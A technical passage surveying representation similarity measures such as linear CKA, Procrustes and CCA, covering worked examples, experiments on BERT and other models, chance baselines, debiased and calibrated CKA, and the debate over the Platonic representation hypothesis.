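Centring removes the effect of a common mean on CKA, but not the effect of a direction along which the inputs vary widely. Suppose two 768-dimensional representations share one direction with a variance of 100, while the other 767 directions each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the two. The shared direction accounts for 100 of the 867 units of variance, or 11.5%.

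Each inner product in CKA's two tables is a sum with one term per direction. Across pairs of inputs, the term for the shared direction has a variance of $100^2=10{,}000$. The other 767 terms have a variance of 1 each. The shared direction therefore causes 10,000/10,767 of the variation in the inner products. It contributes the same values to both tables and nothing else matches, so this fraction is also the CKA score. Procrustes similarity (the cosine of the angular version) and mean squared CCA give very different results:

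$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}767}=0.93,\qquad \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F}=\frac{100}{867}=0.115,\qquad \frac{1}{p}\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{1}{768}=0.001$$

Procrustes similarity falls between CKA and CCA because it weights a shared direction by its variance, while CKA uses the squared variance and CCA ignores variance. All three values hold in the limit of many inputs. In small samples, chance overlaps raise all three scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA can then approach 1 even for random matrices.

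Each number correctly measures a different property. The CKA of 0.93 means that mostly the same pairs of inputs have high inner products in both representations. The Procrustes similarity of 0.115 is the share of the total variance that a rotation can align. The CCA score of 0.001 is the share of each representation's variation that a linear map can recover from the other, when all directions are weighted equally.

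A shared direction can dominate CKA while holding little of the variance. If two representations share one direction and their other 767 directions are unrelated, each with variance 1, CKA reaches 0.5 once the shared direction's variance is about 28, or 3.5% of the total. Procrustes similarity reaches 0.5 only when that variance is 767, half of the total.

High-variance directions can also hide agreement. If the two representations agree on the 767 minor directions and differ only on the dominant one, CKA is 0.07. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar effect for noise spread over many dimensions. If one of two otherwise identical representations contains enough irrelevant noise, CKA is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions that carry signal and $P$ is the number of inputs.

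Two networks that compute the same function can have a low CKA too. A network can hold many copies of one feature and divide the outgoing weights by the number of copies, which leaves the next layer's input unchanged. In the example, copying one minor coordinate until it appears 1,000 times in one of two identical representations raises the variance along that direction from 1 to 1,000 and lowers CKA from 1 to 0.11. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push linear CKA to zero for some pairs of networks with the same function.

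Replacing CKA with RSA on Euclidean distances would not solve the problem. If the activations in the original example are normally distributed, the Pearson correlation between the two tables of squared distances is also 0.93. *Contravariance Theory* explains more generally why raw RSA and raw CKA scores usually rise and fall together.

### Changing CKA without changing function

A few inputs can create a dominant direction by themselves. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two copies of the same representation and shifted some of the inputs in one copy by a distance $c$ in a fixed direction. They proved that as $c$ grows, CKA between the copies approaches

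$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $S$ is the smaller of the two groups that the shift separates, $\rho$ is its share of the inputs, and $\bar{x}_S$ is its mean in the original centred representation. PR, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions the representation effectively uses. It is 768 if all 768 directions have equal variance and about 70 in the worked example. In that example, the limit is 0.0008 when a single typical input out of 10,000 moves, even though the other 9,999 stay in place.

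This happens only if the input moves a long way. In the example, a shift of about 35 times the input's own length lowers CKA to 0.70. The table compares the three measures on this case and the ones above.

| How the two representations are related | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree only on the dominant direction | 0.93 | 0.115 | 0.001 |
| They agree on everything except the dominant direction | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
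| Identical, except that one minor coordinate appears 1,000 times | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Identical, except that one input in 10,000 has moved by 35 times its length | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

Procrustes similarity is more robust to the outlier, but not immune. If the input moves far enough, that score also approaches zero.

Such a shift need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the shift, that layer's output doesn't change. Davari and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They found the boundaries that best separated the classes in the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images, then moved one class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to zero, while the same linear classifier still sorted over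 90% of each set correctly. Moving a single image's activations much further had the same effect.

They also retrained the classifier to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. After retraining, it could have high CKA between all of its layers or low CKA between all of them, with an accuracy of 85.5% in one case and 85.4% in the other. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot. The optimisation raised the scores by moving part of one class far away from everything else, which is the method the theorem describes, without being set up to do so.

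High CKA did not guarantee similar features either. The early layers of a normally trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network all had high CKA with one another, but their filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on their activations did not perform equally well.

These experiments show that CKA can fail to track function, but not how often this happens without someone arranging it. Davari and colleagues, who used synthetic data and image models, say that the problematic shifts may never occur in many applications, and they don't advise researchers to abandon CKA. Still, Nguyen and colleagues traced high CKA between the late layers of large image models to a few dominant data points that had arisen in ordinary training. In language models, Timkey and van Schijndel found the first token of a text far from other tokens along the highest-variance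 dimension, so a study that mixes first tokens with others may contain a subset shift that nobody introduced on purpose.

### Tests on BERT

To choose between measures, a researcher needs evidence of which representations really differ. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used the models' behaviour as that evidence. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity).

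They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and three versions of CCA, focusing on projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, because it performed far better than the two unweighted averages. PWCCA gives more weight to a canonical correlation if the corresponding weighted sum of columns resembles many of the layer's neurons:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,a_j\rangle|$$

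Here $h_i$ contains the values of the $i$-th weighted sum over the inputs, and $a_j$ contains the activations of neuron $j$.

Their main language models were ten 12-layer BERT models, each pre-trained from a different seed. To test specificity, they took five pairs of these models and measured the distance from every layer in one model to every layer in both. Models that differ only in their seed make highly correlated predictions on ordinary data, so the same layer in two models should be fairly close. But under PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance was in between, and could distinguish layers only if they were four or five apart.

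Ding and colleagues attribute PWCCA's failure to low-variance components. Random starting weights make the noise in these components differ between models, while successive layers of one model tend to preserve the components. A measure that overemphasizes them therefore overstates the similarity between layers of one model and understates the similarity between separately trained models.

The sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's activations, starting with the one that had the least variance. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, measured the loss of information by classifying film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. With all of the last layer's components, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A change counted as detectable once the distance between the original and the reduced activations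 exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the 768 components remained, by which point the probe had lost over half of its advantage over guessing. The worked example shows why, since CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.96 after all 767 minor directions are deleted, whereas Procrustes similarity falls to 0.34.

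Ding and colleagues give a similar explanation for a simplified case in which two representations have the same principal directions but different singular values (the square roots of the variances, up to a constant factor). The squared Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between the singular values, whereas CKA depends on products of their squares.

The deletion test is somewhat artificial, because no ordinary training run removes components in order of variance. It also favours any measure that gives small components more weight. But the fall in probe accuracy shows that some of those components carried information, and two trained models could differ in them while having similar large components.

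### Rank correlations and a challenge set

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a more general score. They collected a set of representations and chose a reference, usually the one with the highest accuracy on some task. For every other representation, they calculated the distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. The score is the rank correlation between the two. It should stay below 1 even for a good measure, because representations also differ in ways that a single task can't reveal.

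The table gives the Spearman correlations for the language models. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. HANS contains sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, and the two stress tests cover antonyms and numerical reasoning. For HANS and the stress tests, the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a specific task) and recorded their activations only on ordinary sentences.

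| What varies between the representations | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | QNLI, by probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | SST-2, by probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | SST-2, by probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
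| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance is the best measure in only one row, where all three are weak, but it is usually close to the best. Its average score over the six rows is 0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. CKA does slightly better when the layer varies. It does worse when the representations differ in their small components, by a larger margin in BERT's last two layers than in layer 10.

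The HANS result complicates the earlier specificity test because some of the differences between seeds that looked like noise were linked to real differences in behaviour. All 100 models in the HANS comparison came from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They performed about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. On average, CKA was the least informative measure of these behavioural differences. In the last layer its correlation with them was 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes distance and 0.574 for PWCCA, though CKA did slightly better than both in layers 6 and 7.

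Ding and colleagues call the stress tests a challenge set. The tests used 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pre-training seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. No measure's correlation averaged above 0.25 across the eight layers, and on the numerical test most layers gave correlations indistinguishable from zero. Correlations were also low for 100 image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corrupted photographs, averaging 0.060 for Procrustes distance and 0.057 for CKA. The researchers suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between models, or that the combined effect of both kinds of seed is hard to capture. Replacing CKA with either of the other measures would not have helped with this kind of question.

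Tests on image models rank the measures differently again. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Hayne and colleagues deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that CKA and Procrustes distance both tracked the change in function better than CCA measures did. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) replaced a layer's trained weights with either its initial weights or new random ones. Linear CKA distinguished the two replacements, but it predicted the resulting accuracy less well than two other data-based measures, activation disagreement and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions.

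### ReSi: rankings that change with the model

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, made a much broader comparison, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Their benchmark has six tests. Two of them compare similarity scores with the models' predictions:

- **Accuracy difference:** do models with more similar representations have more similar accuracy?
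- **Output difference:** do they also give more similar answers to individual inputs?

The other four start from models that should differ because of how the researchers trained them or which layer they used:

- **Label randomisation:** can the measure separate models trained on correct labels from models that memorised random ones?
- **Shortcuts:** can it separate models that learned to rely on a planted clue from those that did not?
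- **Augmentation:** can it separate models trained on different amounts of altered data?
- **Layer order:** does similarity fall as layers get further apart?

The language models were BERT with different pre-training seeds, ALBERT (a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer) and SmolLM2, a text-generating model with 1.7 billion parameters. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues fine-tuned each on SST-2 and on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Except in the layer test, they compared only the final hidden layer.

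Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the upper half, while RSA did not stand out. On this basis, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models. Distance correlation is closely related to CKA, but compares distances between inputs rather than their inner products.

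CKA ranks first for language, but the results differ greatly between models and datasets. The next table shows the Spearman correlation, in the output-difference test, between the similarity of two models' representations and the similarity of their predicted probabilities. Aligned cosine rotates one representation onto the other, then averages the cosines between matching inputs.

| Measure | BERT, MNLI | ALBERT, MNLI | SmolLM2, MNLI | BERT, SST-2 | ALBERT, SST-2 | SmolLM2, SST-2 |
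|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Distance correlation | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| RSA | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Procrustes | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Aligned cosine | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| PWCCA | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.53 | −0.32 | no result | no result |

For SmolLM2 on MNLI, CKA gives almost no information about which models behave alike, and PWCCA is among the better measures. For the same model on SST-2, CKA does much better than Procrustes distance. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Each correlation is computed from the 45 possible pairs of ten models, so it must reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant. The pairs also aren't independent, since each model appears in nine of them.

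The tests with planted differences also produced conflicting rankings of the measures. In BERT on SST-2, aligned cosine scored 0.99 out of 1 at separating models trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels, while CKA scored 0.59 and Procrustes distance 0.49. On the shortcut test with the same model, measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours did best, at 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38. In SmolLM2 on SST-2, CKA scored higher than the nearest-neighbour measures on the shortcut test, at 0.87 against 0.70 to 0.74.

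PWCCA performed much as it had for Ding and colleagues. It ordered the layers of BERT perfectly, but its scores between separately trained models on SST-2 correlated in the wrong direction (−0.32). CKA's strong overall result for language doesn't contradict the deletion test, because none of the six ReSi tests isolates a difference in low-variance directions.

A change in preprocessing can matter as much as a change of formula. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether each representation is first rescaled to the same overall size. For BERT on SST-2, the version without rescaling scored 0.86 on label randomisation, and the version with rescaling scored 0.49. Klabunde and colleagues did not try other kinds of preprocessing, so their results don't show whether standardising the activations would improve CKA.

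*From Layers to Networks* (2026) proposes measures that compare several layers of two networks at once, and tests them against 24 existing measures on the ReSi benchmark's models, including those for SST-2. It describes the performance of similarity measures as "very task-dependent". SmolLM2, the largest language model in the original benchmark, is small by current standards, and the benchmark tests it only as a fine-tuned classifier, so the rankings may not carry over to large models that generate free text.

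### Why no measure is neutral

The main objection to looking for a better measure is that every measure involves a decision about which differences count. CKA's low sensitivity to small components is a defect if those components matter to the question, but some researchers want this property. *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making a model forget part of its training data, uses CKA partly because mild stretching of the dimensions, which the paper treats as a by-product of random training noise, hardly changes the score. Ding and colleagues found that the same kind of stability allowed a representation to lose most of its components without a detectable change in CKA.

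The choice of measure affects current work on language models. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to measure how much a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, changes a model's activations. It counts a layer as affected if its average CKA with the no-prompt version is below 0.95. The paper proves that for small changes, the drop in CKA grows only with the square of the change, and interprets this as useful robustness. In the worked example, the correlation between old and new values could fall to 0.55 in all 767 minor directions before CKA fell below 0.95. A layer that counts as unaffected may therefore have changed in most of its directions. The paper does point out that equal CKA scores don't imply identical activations.

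Tests against behaviour require the same kind of decision. Ding and colleagues had to choose the tasks, and a direction that is useless for judging film reviews may be essential for something else. Davari and colleagues treat a shifted class as unchanged because a linear classifier can still recognise it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) takes the same position and proposes a measure based on "latent functional maps" that is stable under such shifts, while CKA falls. This stability is an advantage for questions about classification, but it would be a disadvantage in a study of how far apart a model places different topics, because the shift is part of what the researcher wants to detect.

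Measures also differ in whether they depend on the distances between inputs or only on the order of those distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) considers two representations that rank all distances between inputs identically but don't have the same distances. Every input has the same nearest neighbours in both, so neighbour-based measures give a perfect score, as does RSA with Spearman's correlation. CKA can still be below 1, because it also depends on how the distances in one representation map to those in the other.

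Model stitching avoids geometric measures by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection and checking whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that stitching scores are easier to interpret, because CKA values "do not carry any intuitive meaning". But the connection can amplify a weak direction or shrink a strong one, so a good result shows only that the second network can use the information after such an adjustment. The two networks may still give that information different prominence.

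Changing the measure can also amount to correcting the activations. If a researcher rescales both representations so that all their principal components have equal variance, linear CKA equals mean squared CCA. In the worked example, this rescaling lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.001. The rescaled CKA also has the weakness that Kornblith and colleagues proved for CCA in layers with at least as many dimensions as inputs.

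No measure is neutral, but some suit a given question better than others. If a study's conclusion depends on low-variance directions, the deletion test is a good reason not to rely on CKA alone. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each to the kind of similarity it captures. High CKA with low Procrustes similarity and low CCA suggests that two representations agree mainly on a few strong directions, while the opposite pattern suggests that a few strong directions are obscuring widespread agreement.

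## The view that scores need a baseline

In the worked example, where two 768-dimensional representations share only one direction, which has variance 100, CKA is 0.93 in the limit of many inputs. Real studies often use about a thousand inputs and layers that are thousands of dimensions wide, and chance alone can then produce a high score. Some researchers therefore hold that a raw score means little without knowing what unrelated representations would score. Ethayarajh applied this idea to single cosines by subtracting the average for random words. For whole representations, the baseline can come from random numbers, shuffled inputs, or copies of a model that differ only in their seed.

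### The chance level of CKA

Linear CKA is the cosine between two tables of inner products, and these tables resemble each other even if the representations are unrelated. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 in $d$ dimensions. An input's inner product with itself averages $d$, whereas its inner product with another input averages 0 and has a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$. Both tables therefore have large positive numbers on the diagonal. For $n$ inputs, the diagonals add about $nd^2$ to the numerator of CKA, while the other entries cancel on average. The squared length of each table is about $nd^2+n(n-1)d$, so

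$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n(n-1)d}=\frac{d}{n-1+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Lowering it to 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per dimension, which is about 78,000 inputs for the wider layer.

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so the effective dimension replaces $d$ in the formula. The effective dimension is the participation ratio from Davari and colleagues' theorem, and it is about 70 in the worked example. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is therefore $70/(1023+70)$, or 0.06. If the dominant direction had a variance of 2,500, the effective dimension would be 1.7 and the chance level 0.002.

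A dominant direction therefore lowers the score of unrelated representations, although it raises the score of representations that share it. This affects the choice of control. In the example, random numbers with the same width as the activations give a chance level of 0.43, while shuffling the rows of one activation matrix, which preserves its variances, gives 0.06. A CKA of 0.40 would look like noise against the first control but like clear evidence of a relationship against the second. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average over all possible shuffles as $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}/(n-1)$, with both participation ratios calculated from the sampled activations.

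Correcting the activations makes a baseline more necessary. Removing the dominant direction from both representations in the example raises the effective dimension from 70 to 767, and the chance level of CKA on 1,024 inputs from 0.06 to 0.43. Nothing else in the two representations matches, yet they would still score about 0.43, which a reader could mistake for moderate similarity. Standardisation has the same effect when the dominant direction lies along one coordinate.

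### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonals cause the inflation, one remedy is to leave them out. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the two tables of inner products with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Kornblith and colleagues, in a later version of their paper, adopted an estimator that Song and colleagues had derived:

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

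$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

The first term compares the off-diagonal entries, and the other two perform the centring. Debiased CKA averages zero over random shuffles and can be slightly negative.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* shows how much this can change a conclusion. Its first test compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns (from 0.07 to 0.71, according to the paper's approximation for unequal widths), while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

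The paper then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people who had viewed the same pictures. It used functional MRI for 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854. Ordinary CKA rose from the early to the late layers of both classifiers, even when the recordings were shuffled. For MEG, the correct and shuffled orders gave equal scores. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for functional MRI in the correct order. It showed no alignment for MEG. Without a control, the ordinary CKA scores for MEG would have suggested a similarity for which there was no evidence.

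Debiasing corrects for the limited number of inputs but does not change CKA's weighting of large directions. In the worked example, debiased CKA is still about 0.93.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a baseline that works for any similarity measure. They wanted to correct two kinds of inflation. One is the effect of width. The other comes from the common practice of comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best score. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 comparisons, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If chance scores have an average of $\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$, and large deviations are rare enough, the expected maximum over $M$ comparisons satisfies

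$$\mathbb{E}[\max]\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

In a simulation with unrelated layers, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Correcting each comparison separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the difference, so they calibrate the maximum itself:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Recompute every score and again keep the highest.
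3. Repeat the shuffle $K$ times, with $K$ between 200 and 500.
4. Sort the $K$ shuffled maxima together with $T_{\text{obs}}$, and take the value at the 95% position as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

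If the pairing of inputs between the models carries no information, the calibrated score is positive at most 5% of the time. The procedure also gives a $p$-value of $(1+m)/(K+1)$, where $m$ is the number of shuffled maxima at or above $T_{\text{obs}}$.

For a single pair of layers, calibration does roughly what debiasing does. Suppose every dimension of $X$ correlates at 0.5 with one dimension of $Y$ and with no other, and all variances are 1. CKA then approaches 0.25 as the number of inputs grows. With 1,024 inputs, ordinary CKA averages 0.57 if the layers have 768 dimensions and 0.85 if they have 4,096. Calibrating these scores with the average chance levels, 0.43 and 0.80, as thresholds gives $(0.57-0.43)/(1-0.43)$ and $(0.85-0.80)/(1-0.80)$, both about 0.25. Calibrated and debiased CKA also agreed closely in simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

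Other measures have different chance levels. The paper reports that Procrustes similarity rises with width and that PWCCA approaches its maximum once a layer has about as many dimensions as there are inputs. RSA has a chance level near zero at any width because it correlates only the distances between different inputs, which excludes the diagonal entries that would inflate the score. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, and does not depend on width or anisotropy.

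### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Baselines became central to a debate about whether neural networks are converging. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. Part of their evidence was that vision and language models score higher on similarity as the language models become more capable. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and width and depth both raise raw similarity scores.

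Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia. They used 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models from five families, which gave 204 model pairs. For each model pair, they took the best score over all layers, as Huh and colleagues had done. The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 model pairs.

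| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in measures that use all distances or inner products became much weaker, while the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed. The researchers found the same contrast when they compared language models with the VideoMAE family of video models. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

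All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, most with $p\approx0.002$, the lowest value that 500 shuffles can give. The calibrated CKA scores therefore do not show that the models are unrelated. Calibration weakened the rise in CKA scores with capability, but the remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is not negligible.

They also concluded that models disagree about the distances between close neighbours, because CKA scores with a very narrow Gaussian kernel were close to 1 but mostly no higher than the shuffled scores. This kernel assigns two inputs a similarity of $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma=0.1$, which is almost zero for nearly any two different inputs in a high-dimensional space. Both similarity tables therefore have ones on the diagonal and values near zero almost everywhere else. Shuffling barely changes such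 tables, so the test has little power to detect agreement.

### Is only local structure converging?

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. Each pair of layers has its own chance level, which depends on the layers' effective dimensions. When a researcher calibrates the best score over all layers, the threshold is close to the highest chance level of any pair, but the best score may come from a different pair.

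Suppose a small model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.40 and the chance level is 0.10 in every layer. Its calibrated score is 0.33. A larger model reaches 0.50 in a layer with the same chance level, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.35. Calibrating the maximum over layers uses the higher chance level, so the score falls to $(0.50-0.35)/(1-0.35)$, or 0.23. It would have risen to 0.44 if the researcher had used only the best-matching layer. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same in every layer.

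The paper tested this explanation on four families of language models and 17 vision models. For each family, it measured the size trend as the rank correlation between model size and score, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Size trend of the best raw CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
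| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level, which could be predicted from the activations of each model alone. The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed where that level grew at least as fast as raw CKA, and persisted in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster. Calibrating CKA at a layer fixed in advance, halfway through the model or at the end, preserved the trend's sign in every family. On this evidence, global convergence remains an open question.

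The evidence has limits. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend in LLaMA-1, to −0.88, although the authors had predicted it would not. All these language models date from 2022 and 2023.

The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, calibration changed the size trend of debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in any family. The second result is easier to explain, because debiased CKA has a chance level of zero in all layers and, with 1,024 inputs, its shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only 0.0014, so calibration should have little to subtract. The papers define their trends differently, which may account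 for some of the disagreement.

Preprocessing had an even larger effect than calibration. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before rescaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, the BLOOMZ size trends halfway through the model were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without clipping, *From Plato to Aristotle* reports trends of −1.00 and −0.92. Dominant dimensions are the most obvious possible cause, since clipping limits them, but the experiment did not isolate their effect. The reversal in neighbour overlap matters because this measure has no chance-level problem. Its ranking of neighbours still depends on distances that a few large values can determine, which shuffling does not correct.

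You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the local interpretation for a different reason. Neighbour overlap asks only which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. The comparison between them therefore mixes two differences, local against global and identity against distance. To separate these, they added a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the share of links that two representations have in common. They also made versions of both measures that give a shared link less weight if its lengths $D_X$ and $D_Y$, relative to the typical large distance in each representation, differ:

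$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

After calibration, both neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally rose with capability. Both scores fell and their trends flattened as $\tau$ decreased. The researchers conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances. However, the stricter settings heavily penalise even small differences in length. A link whose lengths differ by 5% has a weight of 0.95 at $\tau=1$, 0.008 at $\tau=0.01$ and almost zero at $\tau=0.0001$. Low scores at the stricter settings therefore rule out near-exact agreement about distances, but models could still agree approximately.

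Tree overlap is also less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* compared 136 pairs of vision and language models and found that these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The remaining links join separate groups of neighbours, so the case for global convergence would have to rest on them. They matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but their overlap had no established trend with model size.

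Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs, and a baseline does not remove this dependence. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models in the same paper fell from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. The two scores also measure different things, because ten neighbours are 4% of the smaller set and 0.06% of the larger one. Scores were nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images.

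### Artefacts that a permutation baseline misses

Shuffling breaks every match between two representations, including a match on an artefact. Suppose the shared dominant direction in the worked example encodes text length. In the correct order, both models place long texts at one end of that direction, and CKA is 0.93. Shuffling pairs a long text in one model with a random text in the other, and CKA drops to 0.06. The calibrated score is still about 0.93, with the lowest possible $p$-value. The baseline correctly shows that the representations are related, but they are related only through text length.

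A more restricted shuffle can expose the artefact. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups if the inputs are not independent, which keeps the group structure intact. The same technique could test for an effect of text length. If a researcher exchanges only texts of equal length, the shuffled CKA in the example stays at 0.93 because the lengths still match, and the calibrated score is zero. Liu and Shu used a similar placebo, replacing each Reddit comment with a random one of about the same length. However, the researcher has to suspect a particular artefact and needs several inputs in each group.

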